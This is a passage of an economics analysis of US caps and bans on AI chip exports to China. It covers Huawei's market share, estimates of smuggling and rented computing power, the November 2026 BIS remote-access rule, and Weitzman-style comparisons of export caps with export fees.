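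The dates support parts of both arguments. Honda announced its Ohio car plant in January 1980, and Nissan chose Tennessee for a truck plant later that year, both before the restraint began in April 1981. So at least two of the eight plants weren't a response to the restraint itself, although both companies knew Congress might restrict imports. The other companies decided while the restraint was in force, but the yen's steep rise after 1985 would have encouraged them to build in America anyway. The restraint probably brought forward several factories, but it's hard to name one that would never have been built without it.

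Nvidia has no such way around the chip cap. It relies on TSMC to make its chips, and American controls would prevent it from having the advanced ones made in China instead. Any growth the cap causes inside China therefore has to come from Chinese companies, without the experienced foreign producers that trained American car workers.

### Companies cut off from American suppliers

More recent studies examine other US restrictions on sales to China. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 rule that restricted products with military uses. BIS drafted the rule to cover 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so the economists could compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

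Companies that lost access sharply reduced their imports, and other foreign suppliers didn't make up the difference. The companies' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products increased their patent applications in the restricted technologies by 361%, though a percentage that large usually means that they started with few.

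BIS chose which 18 categories to drop after looking at how useful each product was to the military, so the restricted products may be ones that Beijing was already keen to develop. The companies' earlier trends don't suggest this, but they can't rule it out. Also, patents measure invention, and a company can file many without being able to make a competitive product.

Other studies look at the Entity List, which names foreign organizations, including Huawei since 2019, that need a license to buy American technology. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that listed Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones and bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls didn't cover. The affected American suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value and failed to find new customers in the next three years.

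The listed companies themselves seem to have suffered. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that a listing reduced a company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, although most companies survived. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that listed companies filed fewer patents, and less important ones, with the whole decline coming from companies that had worked with American inventors. But several other studies reviewed by Albertson and colleagues find that listed companies patented more.

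The disagreement about patents may not matter much for chips. Han, Jiang and Mei found that Chinese companies in industries more cut off from the United States produced more patents but became less profitable and less productive. A company shielded from foreign competition may work hard to invent what it could once have bought more cheaply.

The findings on suppliers are more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, and Liu and colleagues found a much larger rise. A limit on Nvidia's chips should therefore hurt Alibaba and ByteDance, which buy AI chips, and help Huawei, which sells them. But Huawei is also a buyer. Its Entity List status cut it off from TSMC, and the controls on memory and chipmaking machines also restrict its Chinese manufacturers. The clearest gains may go to the Chinese toolmakers and memory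 producers that supply Huawei.

### How many AI chips does China make?

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, by the count of the research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000, a fall of 44%. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese-language report on IDC's figures, gives these shares:

| Company | Share of accelerators shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
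|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

The five Chinese companies in the table had a combined 47%, and smaller Chinese companies had part of the rest. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) gives a similar estimate of the total Chinese share. According to Jensen Huang, Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls.

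Almost none of Nvidia's 678,000 chips could have been licensed H200s, since shipments of those were still "very few" in mid-July. IDC didn't say which models it counted, but the rest were presumably weaker cards that need no license, or chips that reached China outside the licensing system.

*Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026) reports a very different forecast for the full year. In August, the research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia and AMD together to end 2026 with 10% of the market. For Nvidia's first-half shipments alone to fit within that share, the full-year market would have to be at least 6.8 million chips. IDC's figures imply a total of about two million for the first half, so Chinese companies would have to ship nearly five million in the second. It's more likely that TrendForce and IDC count different products.

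Counting units also overstates how far Huawei has caught up. CNAS's conversion implies that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H200 and about a third of a B200's. If all of Huawei's first-half chips were 910Cs, they would equal around 430,000 H200s, more than the 390,000 that CNAS expected from all Chinese factories in the whole year. If they were all older 910Bs, which have roughly a third of an H200's power, they would equal fewer than 200,000 H200s.

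Huawei's next chips will narrow the gap with older Nvidia products. Under the plan Huawei published in September 2025, the Ascend 960 would have a TPP of about 16,000, nearly the same as the H200's. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will sell the first version in early 2027, about three years after the H200 went on sale. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them into larger systems, and has shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers. This works if the links are fast and the customer has enough electricity. Nvidia is still ahead in training the most advanced models, according to Li's report.

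Huawei acknowledged in September that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). One reason is that the best chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and ASML, the only company that sells them, isn't allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines that need more steps and waste more chips. *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (Electronics360, 2026) predicts that this bottleneck will last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, but that people close to the project thought it unlikely to produce working chips before 2030.

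The other reason is high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis had expected the memory shortage to limit Huawei to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Huawei's shipments suggest that the shortage was milder than expected, or that many of its chips needed less memory. Huawei has also begun using memory of its own design, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

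Some of Huawei's output isn't really domestic. CNAS notes that Huawei probably used Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million processors from TSMC. Each Huawei 910C combines two of these, so they were enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. Chinese companies had also stockpiled enough foreign memory for a similar number. Much of Huawei's recent growth could have come from these stocks. If so, its shipments are weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make than they seem, and growth could slow when the stocks run out.

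### Washington, Beijing or subsidies?

China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the approvals that Chinese companies need for imports. Any one of these could produce the same domestic sales. In the example market, domestic firms sell 200,000 chips under either the cap of 600,000 or a subsidy of $10,000 for each domestic chip. But the subsidy leaves the price buyers pay at $20,000 and the total they buy at 1,200,000 chips, while the cap raises the price to $30,000 and cuts the total to 800,000.

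Prices can therefore help separate the effect of subsidies from that of import limits. Subsidies alone would have left imported chips cheap, but the price of H200 servers in mainland China has roughly tripled, so import limits must account for much of domestic chipmakers' growth.

The history before 2022 also suggests that subsidies weren't enough. China's national chip fund, started in 2014, raised about 340 billion yuan (roughly $50 billion) in its first two rounds, and Nvidia still had nearly the whole market for AI chips. But much of that money went to factories rather than to designers of AI chips, so this is a rough test. Subsidies may also work better now that Chinese companies can no longer count on Nvidia.

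China's solar industry is a reason not to attribute too much to American export controls. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any American export controls on that equipment. It attributes China's weaker progress in chipmaking machines to their greater complexity rather than to the controls. Another CSIS analysis, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, argues that the controls made China's efforts more urgent and better coordinated. Both can be right if China would have tried anyway and the controls made it try harder.

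It is harder to tell how much each government is responsible for limiting China's chip imports. Beijing's limit on H200s was tighter than Washington's in 2026, so raising the American cap would have taken no customers from Huawei. Washington bans Blackwell chips, and no one knows how many Beijing would let in without the ban.

The order of events suggests that American controls and Beijing's import policy both helped Huawei. Its shipments were already growing when Washington banned most of Nvidia's better chips. They kept growing after January 2026, when Washington allowed the H200 and Beijing held back imports. American controls probably created Huawei's opportunity, and Beijing then preserved it. Beijing might not have risked refusing Nvidia's chips if three years of American controls hadn't convinced it that foreign supply was unreliable.

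### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argues that export limits have handed the Chinese market to Huawei, and that American chips should compete there so that the world's AI developers keep building on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued in 2025 that it was a mistake to give Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with a less capable chip. Huawei could use its profits from China to improve its products and then sell them abroad. It is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to the Straits Times summary.

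The argument that caps speed the growth of domestic chipmakers depends on switching costs, which can make the effect of a temporary cap permanent. Most AI developers use Nvidia's software, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting code. Suppose a company needs 40,000 chips and would have to spend $200 million on the move, or $5,000 per chip. An Nvidia chip costs $20,000 and a Huawei chip that does the same work costs $22,000, so the company stays with Nvidia. If a cap raises Nvidia's price to $30,000, the company switches, because it saves $8,000 per chip and the move costs only $5,000. If the cap later ends and Nvidia's price falls back to $20,000, the company won't return, because it would spend another $5,000 per chip to save $2,000.

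Huawei's software is still a weakness. AsiaOne reports that Huawei's AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, while Nvidia counts millions of registered developers. Registration is a looser measure than monthly activity, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

CNAS and others reply that Beijing will replace American chips as soon as Chinese ones are good enough, whether or not Washington sells them. Until then, they expect Beijing to buy what it needs. Janet Egan, who worked on CNAS's analysis of the H200 rule, has called it an illusion that chip sales could trap China inside the American ecosystem. Meanwhile, the sales would give Chinese AI companies a lot of computing power. CNAS calculates that the full H200 and MI325X allowance would nearly equal all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

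Events in 2026 mostly support CNAS on Beijing's intentions. Beijing had begun steering companies toward Chinese chips before Trump agreed to H200 sales, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Officials seem to have recognized the risk that cheap American chips would keep China dependent, and decided to prevent it. Supporters of sales can answer that the offer came too late and included only an old chip. Beijing also let some H200s in once the shortage became serious, which suggests that it can't yet do without them.

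CNAS's argument is also stronger while Huawei can sell everything it makes. In the example with domestic capacity of 200,000 chips, replacing a ban with a cap of 600,000 imports gives China 600,000 more chips. Domestic firms lose no sales, only the extra profit from the shortage. The case for selling is stronger once Huawei has spare capacity, because each imported chip might then replace one of Huawei's.

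### What would settle the argument?

The most useful evidence would be Huawei's sales after a large change in Nvidia's supply. If Nvidia delivered several hundred thousand more chips and Huawei's prices fell while its shipments held steady, the imports would have added to China's computing power without slowing Huawei's current output. If Huawei were left with unsold chips, the imports would have displaced them. The H200 deliveries so far are too small to show either effect, since even 110,000 chips would be about 5% of what companies ship in China in half a year.

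Any effect on future capacity would take longer to appear, and would occur only if Huawei and its manufacturers invested less when Nvidia's sales reduced their profits. If they kept investing at the same rate because the state covered the shortfall, the extra profit from a shortage would add little capacity.

Researchers could also use the House committee's license records to compare Chinese companies with and without American chips. If companies that received H200s did less work on software for Huawei's chips than similar companies that received none, Huang and Sacks would have good evidence of dependence. If both groups moved their software to Huawei's chips at the same pace, perhaps because officials told them to, selling chips would have given Washington little influence. The comparison could be biased, because Beijing may approve imports for the companies that have already promised to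 buy from Huawei.

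## How much trade leaks around a cap?

A cap limits only the chips that buyers import legally. Leakage is supply that reaches restricted buyers outside the cap. Some of it is illegal, such as smuggled chips, and some has been legal, such as computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The buyers' true supply is the sum of all three:

total supply = legal imports + smuggled chips + rented computing

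Chinese companies have probably obtained several times as many restricted chips through the second and third channels as through the H200 licenses.

### Smuggling puts a ceiling on the price

In the example market, a cap of 600,000 chips raised the price of a $20,000 chip to $35,000. Smugglers must weigh the $15,000 they could gain on each smuggled chip against their expenses and the risk of losing the goods or going to prison. If officials seize one chip in five, smugglers must recover the cost of five chips from the four that arrive, so they need at least $25,000 for each.

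Suppose also that smuggling gets harder as it grows, so that the price smugglers need, in thousands of dollars, is

25 + L/40

where L is the number of smuggled chips that arrive, in thousands. Smuggling expands until buyers will pay no more than this. Under the cap of 600,000, that happens at 200,000 smuggled chips and a price of $30,000.

| Legal cap | Smuggled chips | Total | Price | Price without smuggling |
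|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 | $26,250 | $27,500 |
| 600,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| 300,000 | 350,000 | 650,000 | $33,750 | $42,500 |
| 0 (a ban) | 500,000 | 500,000 | $37,500 | no sales |

Each cut of 300,000 in the cap brings in another 150,000 smuggled chips, so buyers lose only half of what the government takes away.

Smuggling also cuts the rent that holders of legal permits earn, from $9 billion to $6 billion under the cap of 600,000, so they would gain from stricter enforcement. If officials seized two chips in five, smugglers would need at least $33,300 per chip, only about 33,000 chips would get through, and the price would rise to about $34,200.

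### Clothing by way of Africa

Textile quotas led to the same behavior. In the early 1990s, the US Customs Service estimated that about $2 billion worth of Chinese textiles and clothing entered the country each year falsely declared as made elsewhere. When the United States traced such shipments to China, it deducted them from China's quota, and a 1994 agreement let it deduct up to three times the amount for repeated violations. This gave the Chinese government a reason to police its exporters, because smuggling could reduce China's legal exports by more than the amount smuggled.

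Lorenzo Rotunno, Pierre-Louis Vézina and Zheng Wang studied a later case in *The Rise and Fall of (Chinese) African Apparel Exports* (2013). In the last years of the Multifibre Arrangement, the United States limited clothing imports from China but admitted clothing from many African countries without quotas or duties. They compared each African country's imports from China with its exports to the United States. The two moved together only in categories where the quota on China was binding, and only for countries that didn't have to meet strict rules about where the cloth came from. They estimated that Chinese goods merely passing through made up as much as 22% of Africa's clothing exports. When the quotas ended in 2005, the price gap that had made rerouting profitable disappeared, and African exports fell.

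### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the published estimates use very different methods. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model and estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 6% (range 1% to 30%) of the computing power that China acquired that year for running AI models, or about 10% (range 1% to 40%) of what it acquired for training them.

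Epoch AI added up specific allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025, they came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Epoch AI warns that the true amount could be higher or lower. Courts haven't yet tested most of the allegations, and the total leaves out any smuggling that nobody noticed.

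The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which compares the chips that factories ship with those it can find in data centers outside China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026) repeated the firm's finding that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. That figure leaves out the chips Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026).

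The number of chips this represents depends on how much power each one needs. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt each. If the figure includes power for the rest of the server and the cooling, an H100 needs perhaps 1.4 kilowatts and a Blackwell chip about 2, so the total would be 750,000 to 1.1 million. Even the low end is well above Epoch AI's count, though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year.

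The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is trade data. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap has innocent explanations: China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent first, and the gap includes ordinary servers that need no license. But servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider too high for anything but AI servers. They put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be around 220,000 chips, less than a third of even the low estimate of how many chips the 1.5 gigawatts represents. The rest of the estimate depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

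Economists have used mismatched trade records to study evasion before. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. The gap between the two records was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax on a product. This matches the theory of leakage, which predicts that traders evade more when evasion is more profitable.

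Official evidence covers much smaller amounts. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025, involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Some related allegations are larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

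Prosecutors can charge only what they can prove, so their cases are a poor guide to the total. The true total by late 2026 is probably at least several hundred thousand chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate of a million could be right, but outsiders can't check enough of its data to be confident.

### What black-market prices measure

When smuggled and legal chips compete for the same buyers, the markup over the ordinary price is a rough measure of the shadow price. It also shows what the last smuggled chip cost to bring in, including the risk. Reported markups have varied widely:

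| Date | Product | Price in China | Compared with the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (Reuters) | Nvidia A100 | about $20,000 | 2 times |
| July 2025 (Financial Times) | Server with eight B200s | about $490,000 | 1.5 times |
| October 2026 (EconoTimes) | H200 | just over $60,000 | at least 2 times |
| 2026 (Ferreira) | B300 server | up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 times |

The B200 markup was about $20,000 per chip. The B300 markup would be around $350,000 per chip if the server held eight, but that figure is based on an asking price at the top of the range, which few buyers may have paid. A seller may also include installation and repairs, since the buyer can't rely on Nvidia for either. None of the prices in the table measures the shadow price of the 50% cap, which hasn't been binding.

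A rising markup could mean that enforcement has improved or that buyers want more chips. The volume of smuggling would help distinguish the two, because better enforcement reduces it and stronger demand increases it. The average value of servers reaching China through Southeast Asia jumped in 2026. SemiAnalysis thinks this happened because more of them were AI servers. If so, demand must explain at least part of the increase in prices.

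Much of the markup that smugglers collect covers their costs. In the example with a cap of 600,000 chips, they take in $2 billion more than the ordinary cost of the 200,000 chips they deliver. About $1.5 billion of that covers their expenses, seized chips and the risks they run, which leaves $500 million in profit for the smugglers with the lowest costs. Nvidia earns its ordinary margin on a chip that is later smuggled, so smuggling may replace some of the sales it loses to a cap. Smuggling also reduces the permit holders' rent and any duty on licensed chips.

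### Renting instead of importing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could legally use one in a data center abroad. The company used the chip over the internet, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power this way wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

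In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips stayed outside the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips from a Malaysian data center but could not freely buy them for its own data center there.

For many purposes, a chip rented abroad is nearly as good as an imported one. Training a model takes weeks, so a short network delay hardly matters. Renters could also use Blackwell chips, which the January 2026 rule kept out of China. But they had to send their data abroad and depend on a foreign owner whom Washington could cut off.

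Renting also limits how much scarcity raises prices. If many data centers compete for Chinese customers and can buy all the chips they want, none can charge much more than its costs. If data centers are scarce, however, their owners can collect part of the premium that would otherwise go to permit holders or smugglers.

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, shows how large this business became. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented computing power to Alibaba and others. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licenses. (Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold 60,000 to 110,000, but some of those may have stayed in Hong Kong.)

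Megaspeed also shows how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and couldn't locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Grunewald avoids the problem by combining the two, estimating that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

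### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of the rental route on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) wrote in a press release that it aimed to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters anywhere in the world now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries.

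"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 330 B200s or, by a TechCrunch estimate cited in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit is low for a business in which one company bought 136,000 chips. Data centers that share work as a single system count together. The requirement also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

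A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China high in these countries. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part, but the exporter must report them.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until January 19, so BIS could still change the details.

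Business slowed within a week. On November 26, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that banks suspended about $500 million in loans to Aolani, a data center company. Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026) reports that the money was for a project linked to ByteDance. More Nvidia chips have appeared for resale, and some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell theirs.

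So far this is mostly evidence of delay. One executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a license, and shipments could resume once guidance is available. The resale listings are a stronger sign that some operators expect to lose their Chinese customers permanently.

### Why the cap matters more when renting stops

Suppose that in the example market, Chinese companies could rent 400,000 chips abroad for the same cost as buying them. The table shows what happens when the exporting government ends this:

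| Legal cap | Renting allowed? | Price | Smuggled chips | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | Yes | $20,000 | 0 | 1,200,000 |
| 900,000 | No | $26,250 | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| 600,000 | Yes | $25,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 600,000 | No | $30,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |

When buyers can rent 400,000 chips, they want only 800,000 imports, so the cap of 900,000 isn't binding. Without renting, they want 1,200,000 imports and the cap binds. The cap of 600,000 is binding in both cases, but the value of a permit doubles from $5,000 to $10,000 when renting ends. Smuggling replaces half of the lost rentals, so the new rule will reduce China's computing power by less than the rented amount unless BIS also gets better at catching smugglers.

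Added demand for imported H200s would run into Beijing's import limits first, since they have held sales far below the American ceiling. But companies that lose their rented chips have a stronger case for import approval, and if Beijing gives way, demand that used to go to Malaysia would count toward the 50% cap. Nvidia's first audit found 86,000 Megaspeed chips. If Chinese customers replaced them one for one with H200s, the purchases would use up about a tenth of Nvidia's estimated ceiling of 850,000.

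## How do caps compare with bans, licensing and export fees?

A cap works best when the harm from exported chips rises steeply past some level and the government knows roughly where that level is. If every extra chip does about the same harm, a fee gives the same protection at a lower cost. The US government has mostly relied on bans and discretionary licenses, which have made supply hard to predict and raised little money.

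A ban is a cap of zero. Discretionary licensing is also a cap, but nobody outside the government knows in advance how large it is or who will get the permits. With an explicit volume cap, the government can give the permits away or auction them. An export fee fixes the charge per chip and lets the quantity vary.

If sellers compete and officials know exactly what demand will be, a cap with free permits, a cap with auctioned permits and an export fee can all lead to the same volume of exports. The choice matters because officials don't know exactly what demand will be.

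### When does fixing the quantity beat fixing the price?

In the boom from the first section, when every chip is worth $10,000 more to its buyer, a cap of 600,000 chips holds sales steady while a $15,000 fee lets them rise to 1,000,000. Suppose that an equally large slump (P = 40 − Q/40) is just as likely:

| | Boom | Slump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold under the cap | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
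| Chips sold under the fee | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Gains from trade under the cap | $19.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Gains from trade under the fee | $27.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $15.5 billion |

The fee does $2 billion better on average because it lets more chips through when they are worth more. But it also allows 400,000 more chips than planned in the boom. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives a rule for weighing the two. Weitzman wrote about a planner who wants a company to produce something useful, such as clean air, without knowing its costs. For chip exports, the useful thing is restraint. Its cost is the lost trade, and its benefit is the harm it prevents. In these terms, his formula becomes

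advantage of the fee = σ² × (d − h) / (2d²)

Here σ² is the variance of the shifts in demand, d is the slope of the demand line, and h is how fast the harm from one more chip rises as exports grow. The formula assumes straight lines and a government that sets the best cap or fee it can before it knows demand. In the example, σ is 10, in thousands of dollars, and d is 1/40. If every chip does the same harm, h is zero and the fee's advantage is the $2 billion in the table. The two tools tie when the harm from the next chip rises by $1,000 for every 40,000 chips exported, and the cap is better if the harm rises faster.

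Uncertainty about harm doesn't affect the choice between a cap and a fee unless harm is linked to demand, and with AI chips it probably is. Buyers want more chips when AI becomes more useful, and it may become more useful to armies and hackers at the same time. If each chip does $5,000 more harm than usual in the boom and $5,000 less in the slump, the fee allows the most exports when chips are most dangerous. This adds $2 billion to the average harm and cancels the fee's advantage.

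The gains in the table include those of Chinese buyers, which Washington has little reason to value. If only American gains count, the cap and the fee do equally well in this example. Exporters with free permits would earn $15 billion in the boom and $3 billion in the slump, and the fee would raise the same amounts. Any tendency for harm to rise would then favor the cap. With a tighter limit, however, the fee would raise somewhat more on average.

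Two features of the chip trade make the choice between a cap and a fee less important than the example suggests. First, Nvidia would raise its own price in a boom, so under a $15,000 fee a monopolist's sales would grow by 200,000 chips instead of 400,000. Second, Weitzman notes that his argument loses its force if a planner can keep adjusting the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security can change its export rules without advance notice or public comment, so if it had the power to charge a fee, it could raise the fee during a boom, though it couldn't recall chips already shipped.

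### Does the harm rise steadily or jump?

Much of the harm from exported chips could rise in proportion to their number, because a company with twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of an AI model, whether the copies write software or break into computers. If so, a fee is a better tool than a cap.

Training is more likely to involve a jump, because a developer can't train a leading model without a large number of chips. Weitzman's examples of a jump include the level of offence that just overcomes a given defence. Suppose that exports above 800,000 chips would do an extra $10 billion of harm. The cap would always keep exports from exceeding that level. Under the fee, exports would exceed it in the boom, adding $5 billion of harm on average, much more than the fee's $2 billion advantage.

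The cap helps only if officials set it at the right level. If the jump came at 1,200,000 chips, exports would not reach it under either tool, and the fee would still be better. If it came at 500,000, exports would pass it every time under the cap but only half the time under the fee. The jump would also move as leading models needed more computing power, so a cap set correctly one year could be wrong a year later.

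Security might instead depend on the ratio of American to Chinese chips. In that case, the first chips China imports do the most harm, which is an argument for a ban. Suppose American companies add 8 million chips in a year and China makes 400,000, a ratio of 20 to 1. Importing 400,000 chips would cut the ratio to 10 to 1, but importing another 400,000 would cut it only to about 7 to 1. In *The economics of compute export controls*, Tom Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The estimate is that without chip exports, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, and that unlimited H200 sales could reduce that to 1.2 times.

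Chips also accumulate, as carbon dioxide does. Karp and Traeger write in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* that economists generally agree that the harm from one more ton of a pollutant that accumulates hardly depends on how much people emit that year. One year's emissions add little to what is already in the air. That reasoning usually favors a tax, but it applies less well to chips. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold.

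ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues that the best policy depends on whether the big advances in AI come before China can make its own chips. If they do, denying China chips now is worth more, even if it helps Huawei later.

Nobody has measured any of these curves. The best argument for a cap may be that demand and danger are linked, because that argument doesn't require officials to know where a threshold is.

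### Smuggling weakens the guarantee

With the smugglers from the previous section, the example market looks like this:

| | Legal chips | Smuggled chips | Total | Total in a boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Cap of 600,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fee of $10,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 |

A boom adds 200,000 chips under the cap, all smuggled, and 400,000 under the fee, all exported legally with the fee paid. The cap still limits the total better, but it loses half its advantage.

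Hwang argues that economists prefer price-based tools partly because they reduce the rent that attracts smugglers, but the fee does this better than the cap only when demand rises, because it keeps the price from rising further. In a normal year, both raise the price to $30,000, and a smuggler avoids the fee just as easily as the cap. Hwang is more convincing when he says that the American charge, a 25% tariff, barely reduces the incentive to smuggle when buyers will pay several times the normal price.

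### The five tools compared

| | Ban | Discretionary license | Free cap | Auctioned cap | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the rent | Smugglers | Whoever officials choose | Permit holders | Treasury, if bidders compete | Treasury |
| Product mix | Best chip below the legal line | Best chip likely to win approval | Better chips, if the cap counts chips | Same as a free cap | No change under a percentage fee |
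| Stockpiling | Strong before it starts | Strong whenever the rules are loose | Weak, unless buyers share an allowance | Weak | Weak, except before an increase |
| Domestic substitution | Strongest | Strong | Moderate, rising with demand | Same as a free cap | Moderate |
| Leakage | Highest | Depends on approvals | Moderate, rising with demand | Same as a free cap | Moderate |
| Certainty about legal quantity | Complete | Low | High | High | Low |

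The two caps have mostly the same entries because buyers pay the same price under both. The only change is who receives the money, which also removes most of the reason to lobby for permits.

The entries for free caps are based mainly on evidence from older quotas, such as those on cars and clothing. The chip trade has provided a good deal of evidence about bans and licenses, but very little about fees and none about auctions.

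### Bans above a line

The controls of October 2022 and October 2023 set a cap of zero on chips above a performance threshold and no limit on chips below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes researcher Haydn Belfield calling them the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. The paper adds that the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling, and stop buyers from renting chips or combining many weaker ones. The controls don't give officials any of these abilities.

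Legal trade in chips below the export-control threshold was large. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s to China in the quarter when Washington blocked them, compared with $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in its best quarter under the looser policy of 2026. The H200s sold under that later policy probably provided more computing power, though. If H20s cost $12,000 to $15,000 each, as news reports suggested, Nvidia sold at most 380,000 of them, with the combined computing power of fewer than 60,000 H200s.

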